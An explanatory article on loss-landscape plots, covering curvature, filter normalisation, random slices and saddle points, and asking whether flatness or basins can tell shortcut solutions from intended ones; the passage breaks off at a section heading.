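# Loss-landscape plots of different solutions to one task: can flatness or basins tell shortcut solutions from intended ones?

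## What does it mean for a network to solve one task in two ways?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cow". Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the training loss, which measures the average mismatch between the network's outputs and the labels in a fixed collection of examples, the training data. The loss comes close to zero when the network fits every example. Most training uses some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

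Once the training data are fixed, a network's loss L(θ) depends only on θ, the full list of its parameters. The loss landscape is L viewed as a function of θ. With two parameters, it would be a surface of hills and valleys. Real networks have thousands to billions of parameters, so researchers usually plot two-dimensional slices of the landscape. A minimum is a parameter setting from which no small change lowers the loss, like the floor of a valley.

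Large networks usually have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data, so many different parameter settings reach a loss near zero. Some of the resulting networks compute nearly the same function. Others fit the same examples by relying on different properties of the input, and they give different answers when the input changes. Researchers have tried to use the loss landscape to distinguish such solutions, by measuring how steeply the loss rises around each one and checking whether a low-loss path connects them.

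### Shortcut and intended solutions

A cue is a property of the input that predicts the label, such as a colour, a background or a particular word. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A shortcut solution is then a setting of the network's parameters that fits the training data by using a cue that fails when conditions change. An intended solution fits the same data by using the feature the designers wanted the network to learn. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". The loss function does not encode what the designers intended, so any link between the landscape and the intended solution has to be indirect. It might arise, for instance, because one cue is simpler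 to compute than another.

The standard image example is recognizing cows. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network can label them correctly by detecting grass. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image tagger photographs of cows in different places. For cows on a pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach photograph, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

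Beery and colleagues then measured the effect of location using wildlife cameras, each fixed in one spot. Their classifier misidentified the animal in 19.06% of images from the locations in its training data and 41.04% of images from new locations in the same region. Cropping the images to a box around the animal cut these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate still more than doubled at new locations, so background is probably not the whole explanation. Lighting and camera angle also vary between locations.

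The text example comes from natural language inference, a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A network could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by using a cruder rule and answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. With the cruder rule, it would wrongly answer yes if the first sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge".

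McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019) searched MNLI, a widely used training set for this task, and found 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a network could handle them by learning a second crude rule about negation. To find out which rule networks had learned, they built HANS, a diagnostic set (test data on which different solutions give different answers). BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored well on MNLI's own test set but got only about 16% right on the HANS examples where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%.

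More recent models have the same weakness. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on accidental links between sentence structure and subject area. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns in real images, and even the strongest models often relied on such patterns.

You cannot tell from training accuracy which rule a network has learned. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars also had more white pixels. A network could therefore solve the task by judging shape, counting white pixels, or checking location. Theirs learned to use location, and its accuracy dropped to chance when location no longer predicted the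 label.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, restate this in terms of parameter space. Suppose the training data contain only red squares, with label 1, and blue circles, with label 2. The parameter settings with zero loss on these images include all those that classify every image by colour and all those that classify every image by shape. No setting belongs to both groups, because a blue square would need label 2 under the colour rule and label 1 under the shape rule. Only an image missing from the training data, such as the blue square, can distinguish the two groups. The zero-loss set can also include settings that follow neither rule consistently, so a network need not be purely one kind or the other.

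### Two kinds of generalisation

A network generalises when it performs well on data outside its training set. Much confusion about loss landscapes comes from using "generalisation" for two things. In-distribution generalisation is performance on new examples from the same source as the training data, which researchers usually measure by setting aside a random part of the data before training. Out-of-distribution generalisation is performance on data from a different source, where some of the correlations in the training data no longer hold.

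Unlike overfitting, shortcut learning can go unnoticed on held-out data. A network that has merely memorised its training examples fails there, but one that detects grass instead of cows passes because the held-out cows are also standing on grass. A network's out-of-distribution score depends on how the test data differ from the training data. In the stars-and-moons task, randomising the size of the objects would defeat the pixel-counting rule but not the location rule.

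Networks trained by the same procedure can have nearly equal in-distribution accuracy but generalise very differently out of distribution. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classification layer. In-distribution accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On HANS sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

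D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many solutions with equally good in-distribution performance. They distinguish this from cases where the shortcut improves in-distribution accuracy, such as a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that the rest of the image lacks, so a network that ignored them would score worse on similar data. Landscape comparisons are most informative when the solutions perform equally well, because a difference in loss then cannot explain a difference in behaviour.

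### Curvature, flatness and basins

At a minimum the slope of the loss is zero, so the local shape depends on second derivatives. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of all of them: the entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameters i and j. For a small displacement δ away from a minimum θ,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ.

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its principal directions. A large eigenvalue means the loss climbs steeply along that direction, and a zero eigenvalue means that, to second order, it does not climb. The Hessian trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, measures total curvature. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that, in practice, training often seems to stop at places that are not true minima, where some eigenvalues are negative.

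Flatness and sharpness describe how slowly or quickly the loss rises as the parameters move away from a minimum. There is no single agreed measure. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, formalise the main ones:

- The volume of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss stays within a chosen amount ε of its value there. A larger volume means a flatter minimum.
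- The Hessian trace, or the Hessian's spectral norm, which at a minimum is its largest eigenvalue. Larger values mean a sharper minimum.
- The largest rise in loss within a distance ε of the minimum, divided by 1 + L(θ). This is a worst-case measure, and again larger means sharper.

Flatness measures can rank the same two minima differently. For example, one minimum might have one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of zero, while another has 100 eigenvalues of 1. Their traces are equal, but the first has a largest eigenvalue 100 times that of the second. Calling a minimum "flat" is therefore ambiguous without naming the measure.

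"Basin" has two senses. The first concerns straight lines between solutions. For solutions θ_A and θ_B, consider the points αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B as α runs from 0 to 1. The barrier between them is the largest value along this line of

L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)],

which is the rise of the loss above a straight interpolation between its two end values. Two solutions with no barrier between them have linear mode connectivity, and a linear basin is a set of solutions that straight lines join in this way. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, use a stricter version, in which the loss must also stay low at every weighted average of the whole set. The restriction to straight lines is deliberate. Earlier work had found curved low-loss paths between any pair of solutions, as *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*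 (2020) notes, so a test that allowed curves would put everything in one basin.

Scimeca and colleagues define a cue's basin of attraction as the set of initial parameters from which training ends in a solution that relies on that cue. The basin depends on the training procedure as well as the landscape, since training from the same starting point with a different step size or order of examples can end in a different solution.

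### A model with two weights

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how two solutions can differ in behaviour while the landscape around them is the same. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Let x₁ stand for the intended feature, say the shape of a cow, and x₂ for grass. Every training example has both, so x₁ = x₂ = 1, and the label is 1. With squared error the loss is

L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

The intended solution (1, 0) puts all the weight on shape, and the shortcut (0, 1) puts it all on grass. Both have zero loss, as does every other point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. D'Amour and colleagues give this kind of problem, with more unknowns than independent equations, as a basic case of underspecification. For a cow on a beach, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the intended solution outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0.

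The first derivative of the loss with respect to either weight is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1), so every entry of the Hessian is 2 at both solutions. Its eigenvalues are 4, along (1, 1), and 0, along (1, −1), and its trace is 4. The largest increase in loss within a distance ε is 2ε² at both solutions. A displacement of (a, b) from either solution gives a loss of exactly (a + b)², so no measurement of the surrounding training loss, at any distance, could distinguish the two.

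For any linear model with squared error, the Hessian depends on the inputs and not on the weights, so all solutions have the same curvature, even if the features differ in size. In a deep network, the Hessian generally changes from one minimum to another, so shortcut and intended solutions could differ in flatness, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

The same model also shows how the two senses of "basin" differ. The loss is zero along the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so both solutions lie in one linear basin. The loss has equal derivatives with respect to the two weights, so gradient descent with small steps changes both weights equally and w₁ − w₂ stays constant. Starting points with w₁ above w₂ therefore lead to solutions that rely more on shape, and those with w₂ above w₁ lead to solutions that rely more on grass. These two sets of starting points are separate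 basins of attraction, even though the solutions they lead to have no barrier between them.

### Three claims

Discussions of flatness and shortcuts often run together three claims that need separate evidence:

- Flat minima generalise. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, state the hypothesis this way: minima generalise better when changes to their parameters do not raise the training loss much. The standard theoretical arguments for it concern in-distribution generalisation, at which a shortcut solution can also succeed.
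- Shortcut solutions are flat. This compares solutions that fit the same training data with different cues. It could be true alongside the claim that flat minima generalise, provided "generalise" means in-distribution.
- Different solutions lie in different basins. In the work of Juneja and colleagues this means linear basins, with a barrier on the straight line between networks that follow different rules. Two solutions can be equally flat and still have a barrier between them.

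## How is a two-dimensional picture of the landscape made?

To draw a two-dimensional slice of the loss landscape, researchers choose a plane that passes through the trained network and plot the loss only at points on that plane. In *FuNNscope*, Doknic and Möller (2022) compare the slice to an MRI image, which shows density on a single plane through the body. They object to the common habit of calling these plots projections, because nothing outside the plane is flattened onto it.

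Most published pictures are random slices, on a plane that two random directions span. The standard recipe comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*:

1. Train the network and call its final parameters θ*. This point is the centre of the picture.
2. Draw two random directions, δ and η. Each is a list of numbers as long as θ*, with every entry drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution.
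3. Rescale both directions to suit the size of the network's weights.
4. Choose a grid of values for α and β, for example 51 evenly spaced values of each between −1 and 1.
5. At each grid point, set the parameters to θ* + αδ + βη, run the training examples through the network without training it further, and record the average loss L(θ* + αδ + βη).
6. Draw contour lines through points of equal loss, as on a hiking map, or plot the loss as a height.

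A 51 by 51 grid needs 2,601 evaluations of the loss. For ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, this took Li and colleagues about an hour on a workstation with four graphics processors. The two directions are nearly always close to perpendicular because the space has so many dimensions, though step 2 doesn't require it. The typical cosine of the angle between them is roughly √(2/(πn)) for n parameters, or about 0.0008 for a million.

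Step 3 looks like a technicality, but without it the plots can be badly misleading.

### The rescaling symmetry

Take a network with two weights, f(x) = b·relu(ax), where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Most image classifiers use this function, or a close relative, between their layers. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with label 1. For positive a, the squared-error loss is

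L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss. They also compute the same function, since multiplying a by 10 makes the output of relu ten times as large and dividing b by 10 cancels this increase.

Their surroundings in parameter space look very different, though. Raising b by 0.1 at (1, 1) gives a loss of 0.01. The same change at (10, 0.1) doubles b and gives a loss of 1. At any solution with ab = 1, the second derivatives are 2b² with respect to a and 2a² with respect to b, so the Hessian trace is

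2a² + 2b²,

which equals 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). By this measure one network is fifty times as sharp as the other, and the two are the same network in every way that matters.

Larger networks have this symmetry at every relu unit. You can multiply the weights and bias feeding a unit by any positive number, divide the weights leaving it by the same number, and get an equivalent network, as Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) point out in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*. Dinh and colleagues based their argument against flatness measures on this. Batch normalisation, a common component that rescales each layer's outputs to a standard mean and variance, makes the size of the preceding weights irrelevant even without a compensating change in the next layer. The symmetry depends on the architecture. In NIPS's published reviews, a reviewer of *Visualizing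 the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2018) complained that it does not generally hold for networks with nonlinear functions other than relu, and that every experiment in the paper used relu.

### Filter normalisation

The problem in the example arises because the same absolute step is used for weights of different sizes. A step of 0.1 is 10% of a weight of 1 but 100% of a weight of 0.1. Scaling the steps to the size of the weights fixes this.

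Li and colleagues do this one filter at a time. In a convolutional network, a filter is a small block of weights that the network slides across an image to detect one pattern. In a fully connected layer, it is the set of weights feeding one unit. If d is a random direction, and d_ij and θ_ij are the parts of d and θ* that belong to filter j of layer i, filter normalisation replaces

d_ij with (d_ij / ‖d_ij‖) · ‖θ_ij‖,

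where ‖·‖ is the norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The random direction keeps its orientation within each filter but takes on that filter's size.

In the two-weight network each weight is a filter by itself, so a normalised direction is just (±a, ±b), with random signs. Moving a distance α along it changes the weights to a(1 ± α) and b(1 ± α). Because ab = 1 at a solution, the loss there is

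((1 ± α)(1 ± α) − 1)²,

and a and b have dropped out. The curvature of this function at α = 0 is 8 if the two signs agree and 0 if they differ, which averages to 4. It is 4 at (1, 1) and 4 at (10, 0.1). With unnormalised Gaussian directions of unit variance, the corresponding averages are the two Hessian traces, 4 and about 200.

This cancellation is exact when the rescaling multiplies a whole layer and divides the next by the same factor, and also for filters that feed into batch normalisation. It is only partial when the rescaling applies to a single unit in a plain ReLU network, because each weight leaving that unit is only one entry in a filter of the next layer, so the filter's norm does not shrink in proportion.

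A filter whose weights are all zero gets a direction of zero, so its weights stay fixed across the plot. *Intriguing Properties of Dynamic Sampling Networks* (2025) had this problem with layers that start training at zero, and scaled its directions using gradient updates instead. Fan and colleagues warn that working out which weights form a filter can be cumbersome in new architectures. When they repeated their experiments without the normalisation, their conclusions mostly held.

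### What Li and colleagues found

Gradient descent usually estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. Many researchers thought that small batches lead to flat solutions that generalise well, and large batches to sharp ones that generalise poorly. Li and colleagues tested this with VGG-9, a nine-layer classifier with batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained one network with batches of 128 images and another with 8192, then plotted the loss along the straight line through the two solutions.

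At first the plot matched the common view. The small-batch solution was in a wide valley and had a test error of 7.37%, while the large-batch solution was in a narrow one and had a test error of 11.07%. But when both were trained with weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each update, the large-batch solution had the wider valley. The small-batch network still generalised better, with a test error of 6.00% against 10.19%, so the wider valley no longer went with the lower test error.

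The size of the weights explains this. Both networks made the same number of passes through the data, so the small-batch network received roughly sixty times as many updates. Without weight decay, weights grow steadily during training, so the extra updates left this network with larger weights. A fixed step then changed them by a smaller proportion, which made the valley look wide. With weight decay, the extra updates shrank the weights more, so they ended up smaller and the valley looked narrow. Because of batch normalisation, the size of these weights did not affect what the networks computed.

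Li and colleagues then plotted each solution separately along random filter-normalised directions. In these plots, the large-batch minima looked sharper, "although not dramatically so", and they also had higher test errors. A coarser rule, which matches the norm of each layer instead of each filter, worked less well. Under that rule, the flatter-looking of two small-batch networks trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, had the higher test error (7.80% against 7.44%).

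They repeated the comparison on ResNet-56, with batches of 128 and 4096 and with both plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. The test errors were:

| Training method | Weight decay | Batch size 128 | Batch size 4096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | none | 8.26% | 13.93% |
| SGD | 0.0005 | 5.89% | 10.59% |
| Adam | none | 9.55% | 14.30% |
| Adam | 0.0005 | 7.67% | 12.36% |

Large batches did worse in every row, by about five percentage points. Line plots between the paired solutions were as unreliable a guide to this difference as they were for VGG-9. Li and colleagues also drew filter-normalised plots of all eight networks. Overall, they concluded that sharpness on normalised plots correlates well with test error, even across different architectures.

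The best-known pictures in the paper compare architectures. A skip connection carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. With skip connections, ResNet-56 had smooth, nearly convex contours and a test error of 5.89%. Without them, the surface was jagged, with steep walls in some directions, and the error was 13.31%. The difference in error grew with depth. The 20-layer networks looked much alike and had errors of 7.37% with skip connections and 8.18% without, while the 110-layer networks had errors of 5.79% and 16.44%. Making the layers of ResNet-56 with skip connections eight times wider flattened the picture further and cut the error to 3.93%.

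This is weaker evidence about flatness than it looks. The ResNet-56 without skip connections, whose plot was jagged, still misclassified 6.49% of its own training images, compared with 0.05% for the version with skip connections, so the two plots do not compare two good solutions to one task. When Li and colleagues trained the network without skip connections using smaller steps, its training error fell to 0.70% and its test error to 10.83%. They also judged sharpness by looking at the plots, and another of the NIPS reviewers described the conclusions as "eyeball based". All these test errors measure in-distribution generalisation. The paper includes experiments that change the batch size or the architecture, but none that change the cue a network relies on.

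### Choices that change the picture

Filter normalisation settles the length of the directions, but the person drawing the plot still has several decisions to make.

Using the full training set in step 5 is slow, so some researchers use a sample. For example, *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) computes the loss on 1,024 training images at 1,600 grid points. It also moves the weights of only one layer at a time, along directions of length 1, so its plots are not comparable with filter-normalised plots of a whole network. Other researchers add a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the plotted loss. This brings back the scale problem, because a² + b² is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

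For shortcuts, the choice of data matters even more. In the earlier model of cows and grass, the training loss was identical around the intended solution (1, 0) and the shortcut (0, 1). If you instead plot the loss for a cow on a beach, which is (w₁ − 1)², it is 0 at the intended solution and 1 at the shortcut. The plot now distinguishes the two, but you could also do so without a plot by testing the network on that image at each solution.

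The range and scale of the axes can make a jagged landscape look smooth. In *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Li and Zhan (2024) checked the code behind the jagged pictures. Moving the weights of a network without skip connections can raise the loss as high as 100,000, which makes everything else look flat on an ordinary vertical axis. The original plots used a logarithmic axis, which makes the bumps visible. In Li, Li and Zhan's own 56-layer version, nearly all the bumps lay above the loss of random guessing, which is about 2.3 for ten classes. When they widened the horizontal axes to run from −4 to 4 with the same number of grid points, the surface looked smooth, probably because the more widely spaced points missed the bumps.

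Li, Li and Zhan conclude that jagged regions appear only around poorly trained networks or where the loss is worse than guessing, and are hardly worth studying. Their plots of the 56-layer network support the claim about loss worse than guessing well. They had less evidence for the 110-layer network, because their copy reached only 10.09% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what guessing would give, whereas the original had reached about 84%.

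Batch normalisation complicates the plot because, in normal use, the network standardises each layer's outputs with averages it stored during training, and those averages are out of date as soon as the weights move. Li and colleagues left the batch-normalisation parameters fixed in their random slices. Li, Li and Zhan recalculated the averages at each point by passing the data through the network again. On a line between two solutions, the averages can't stay fixed, because they would give the wrong loss for at least one endpoint.

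A different random draw gives a different plane. Li and colleagues plotted ten one-dimensional slices for each VGG-9 solution and found that their shapes were very similar. Repeated two-dimensional plots of the jagged ResNet-56 landscape differed visibly, although all were jagged. A single plot is therefore fairly reliable for a smooth landscape, but the position of any particular bump in an irregular one means little.

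### Other kinds of slice

A random slice shows the landscape around one solution. It is nearly useless for relating two solutions, because a random slice through one will almost certainly miss the other. To compare them, researchers choose the directions so that the slice passes through both.

The simplest choice is the straight line between two parameter settings. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this approach, plotting the loss at a series of points along the line. If the line runs from the starting point of training to the solution, the plot shows whether training could have gone straight there. For most of their networks, the loss fell smoothly all the way. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, confirmed this on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, but found that in larger modern settings the loss stays high until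 close to the solution.

When both ends of the line are solutions, the loss along it tests for linear mode connectivity. Goodfellow and colleagues found barriers between solutions from different random starts. They also noticed that two solutions with a barrier between them may still solve the task in the same way. For example, in the two-weight relu network, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute exactly the same function, and a curve of zero loss, b = 1/a, joins them. But the straight line between them crosses a large barrier, since at its midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), the loss is (3.025 − 1)², or about 4.1.

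*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) describes how to construct the plane that exactly contains three solutions, w₁, w₂ and w₃. The first axis points along u = w₂ − w₁. The second points along what remains of w₃ − w₁ after subtracting its component along u, which makes it perpendicular to the first. Dividing each vector by its length gives both axes the same scale.

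They drew such a plane through three independently trained copies of ResNet-164, and each copy lay in its own isolated pit. Then they kept two of the copies and replaced the third with a point trained to be the bend in a path between them. In the new plane, a curved valley joined the two pits. The training loss reached 5.53 on the straight line between the copies but never exceeded 0.098 on the curve. Two solutions that look separate in one plane may therefore be connected in the full space, since another plane through them may contain a low-loss path between them.

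The last common kind of slice shows the training path. Random directions don't work for this because they are nearly perpendicular to the path and capture almost none of its movement. Li and colleagues recorded the parameters after each pass through the data, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they varied most. The top two directions become the axes. These plots can show how a training run moved across the loss contours. In some VGG-9 runs, for instance, the path circled the solution while the steps were large and dropped towards it once the steps became smaller.

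The two axes captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in the VGG-9 paths, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that training happens in very few dimensions. This is weak evidence, because Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that a long, purely random walk in a high-dimensional space gives similar numbers. Its k-th principal direction accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or about 61% for the first and 15% for the second. The random walk also traces a smooth arc when plotted on its first two principal directions, so a smooth curve in such a plot may have nothing to do with the landscape. The axes also differ between training runs, so comparing two of these plots cannot show which solution is flatter.

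## What does a random slice measure, and what does it hide?

Close to a solution, the curvature in a random slice is a noisy estimate of the Hessian trace. To see why, apply the second-order approximation of the loss to a step of α along a direction δ from a solution θ*:

L(θ* + αδ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½α² δᵀHδ.

The curvature of the plotted line is therefore δᵀHδ. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian H has a trillion entries, and a line plot reduces them all to this one number.

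### The average slice

Suppose each entry of δ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of H, and let zᵢ be the component of δ along the i-th principal direction. Then

δᵀHδ = Σ λᵢzᵢ².

A Gaussian distribution of this kind looks the same from every angle, so the zᵢ are also independent normal draws with mean 0 and variance 1. Each zᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the slice's curvature has

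mean Σλᵢ = tr(H) and variance 2Σλᵢ².

Statisticians use the same fact in Hutchinson's method, which estimates the trace of matrices too large to write down. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, used it to estimate the trace from line plots. They took two test functions with known traces of 0 and 600, fitted a parabola to 50 points on each random line, and averaged the results. Their estimates converged about as quickly as those from Hutchinson's method. The fit works only if the plotted range is short enough for the loss to follow a parabola.

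In a two-dimensional plot, the second direction η has curvature ηᵀHη, whose mean is also tr(H), and the cross term δᵀHη has mean zero. Averaging many random planes around a solution with a positive trace would therefore give a round bowl with curvature tr(H) in every direction, even if the real landscape were a narrow ravine.

Published plots usually extend far beyond the region where the parabola is accurate. At any distance α, however, the average height of many unnormalised slices is the average loss after adding random noise with standard deviation α to every weight. A random slice therefore indicates how well the network tolerates random changes to its weights.

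Filter normalisation, which matches each filter's part of the direction to the size of that filter's weights, changes what the slice adds up. Let θⱼ be the nⱼ weights of filter j, and let Hⱼⱼ be the block of the Hessian that contains only second derivatives with respect to those weights. The filter's part of the normalised direction is ‖θⱼ‖uⱼ, where uⱼ is a random vector of length 1. The squares of its nⱼ entries add up to 1 and all have the same mean, which must be 1/nⱼ. The product of any two different entries averages to zero, because positive and negative signs are equally likely. Only the diagonal of the Hessian survives the averaging, and the mean curvature is

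Σⱼ (‖θⱼ‖² / nⱼ) · tr(Hⱼⱼ).

The factor ‖θⱼ‖²/nⱼ is the mean squared weight in the filter. For the two-weight ReLU network, the formula gives 4 at every solution, as before.

A filter-normalised slice therefore still measures total curvature, but with respect to relative changes to the weights. Parameters the researcher holds fixed don't contribute to this measurement.

### Two networks with the same average slice

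Two networks can have the same Hessian trace but very different curvature. Suppose networks A and B each have a million parameters and a trace of 1,000. Network A has one eigenvalue of 1,000 and the rest are zero, while every eigenvalue of network B is 0.001.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mean curvature of a random slice | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation between draws | about 1,414 | about 1.4 |
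| Largest eigenvalue | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Rise in loss after moving 0.1 in the steepest direction | 5 | 0.000005 |

The average slices match because a Gaussian direction in a million dimensions is about 1,000 units long. In B, the whole length contributes, giving 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000. In A, only the component along the one steep direction contributes, and its typical size is about 1.

About 95% of B's slices have a curvature between 997 and 1,003, so one slice is enough to estimate B's average curvature. For A, one slice in ten has a curvature below 16 and one in ten has a curvature above 2,700, so you would need to average about 200 slices to bring the standard error down to 10% of the mean. Plotting one slice of each network could easily make A look much flatter or much sharper than B.

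By the trace, the two networks are equally flat. By the largest eigenvalue, A is a million times as sharp.

In a two-dimensional slice through A, the loss depends on only one combination of α and β, so the contours are parallel straight lines, while in B they are nearly circular. Stretched contours therefore suggest that a few directions account for most of the curvature. Li and colleagues saw markedly stretched contours near the minimum of ResNet-56 without skip connections.

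Round contours are less informative, because they can hide a steep direction. Suppose a third network had one eigenvalue of 100, with the others adding up to 900 and spread evenly over the remaining directions. The curvature of its slices would vary by only about 14% between draws and its contours would look fairly round, yet its steepest direction would be 100,000 times as steep as B's.

Real networks fall between A and B. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes the usual finding that most eigenvalues are close to zero and a few are large and positive. Li and colleagues drew ten slices for each VGG-9 solution and the slices looked similar, which suggests that no single direction dominated, at least after filter normalisation.

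### Saddle points that look like minima

At a saddle point the slope is zero, but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as on a mountain pass. A random slice adds the positive and negative curvatures, so whichever kind has the larger total hides the other.

Böttcher and Wheeler constructed a function with a saddle point that has 1,000 curvatures of +1 and 800 of −1. The curvature along a random direction has a mean of 200 (the trace) and a standard deviation of √(2 × 1,800) = 60, so it is almost always positive. Of the 10,000 random planes they drew through this point, only about 0.5% showed a saddle. Nearly all the others showed a minimum, although the loss falls along 800 perpendicular directions.

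With 500 curvatures of each sign, random planes did better, but about 30% of them still failed to show the saddle. When Böttcher and Wheeler averaged the second derivatives over many planes and then computed the curvatures, the landscape looked flat. When they instead computed each plane's larger and smaller curvature first and then averaged each across planes, the two averages had opposite signs, which correctly indicates a saddle. They needed between 1,000 and 10,000 planes for stable averages, while most published figures use one.

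They then examined two image classifiers that Li and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-56, which has 855,770 parameters, the largest eigenvalue was 5,007.9 and the most negative was −16.4. For DenseNet-121, which has about seven million parameters and a different pattern of skip connections, these values were 1,937.5 and −109.1. Both networks classified every training image correctly and looked like minima on filter-normalised random planes, but training had stopped at points where the loss could still fall.

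A random slice can hide a large relative drop in loss. In the first version of their paper, Böttcher and Wheeler reported that moving DenseNet-121 along its direction of most negative curvature cut the training loss by more than a factor of ten. The test loss there was large, so the lower training loss came with worse generalisation.

*Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2024) describes a milder pattern in small networks trained to approximate a one-dimensional curve. For a ten-layer network, the lowest training loss on a plane through the directions of most positive and most negative curvature was over 26% below the lowest on a random plane. The test loss there was about 6% lower.

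Böttcher and Wheeler advise against using flatness in a random slice to measure generalisation error, because large curvatures of opposite sign can cancel and make a steep landscape look flat. Such cancellation is possible, but their evidence from real networks consists of only the largest and smallest eigenvalues. You would need the sum of all the negative eigenvalues to know how much cancellation occurs.

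The problem also disappears for a network that fits its training data perfectly. The usual losses cannot go below zero, so a point with exactly zero loss cannot be a saddle. Comparisons of shortcuts usually involve two solutions that both come very close to zero loss, and for these the difference between total and worst-case curvature is probably the more serious concern.

### The dispute over weighted averages

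Li and colleagues themselves warned about this in a passage headed "Are we really seeing convexity?". They wrote that the principal curvatures of a random plot are weighted averages of the principal curvatures of the full landscape, with weights that follow a chi-square distribution (the distribution of a squared normal variable). They concluded that if a plot shows negative curvature, the full landscape must have some too, but a plot that looks convex shows only that the positive curvatures dominate.

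Böttcher and Wheeler object that the plot's principal curvatures are not weighted averages of the full landscape's. They are functions of weighted averages of the Hessian's entries. Write A = δᵀHδ, C = ηᵀHη and B = δᵀHη. The two principal curvatures of the plot are then

½(A + C ± √(4B² + (A − C)²)).

For a line plot, Li and colleagues are right. The curvature is Σλᵢzᵢ², where each zᵢ² has a chi-square distribution. Strictly, this is a weighted sum, and dividing it by the squared length of δ makes it a weighted average.

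In two dimensions each side is partly right. A principal curvature of the plot is the curvature along some direction in the plane, so it is still a sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each multiplied by a nonnegative weight. Both of Li and colleagues' consequences therefore hold. But the Hessian determines the directions in which the plot curves most and least, so the weights are no longer independent chi-square draws. In network A, for example, the plot's larger principal curvature averages 2,000 and the smaller is always 0, whereas independent chi-square weights would make both average 1,000. Only the mean of the two curvatures has the trace as its expected value.

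Li and colleagues also checked for negative curvature that their plots might hide. At each point of the plots, they computed the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the full Hessian, λ_min and λ_max, and mapped the ratio |λ_min/λ_max|. Regions that looked convex had ratios near zero, while jagged regions had large negative eigenvalues. For DenseNet, the ratio stayed below 1% over a large part of the plot.

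This is good evidence that the plots did not miss any descent comparable in steepness to the steepest ascent, but a low ratio does not rule out a useful descent. Böttcher and Wheeler's figures give ratios of 0.3% at the ResNet-56 solution and 5.6% at the DenseNet-121 solution, and the tenfold fall in training loss was still possible from the latter. The ratio also ignores how many negative eigenvalues there are. A thousand eigenvalues of −1 would cancel one eigenvalue of 1,000 in the trace, but the ratio would be only 0.1%.

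### Why random directions miss other solutions

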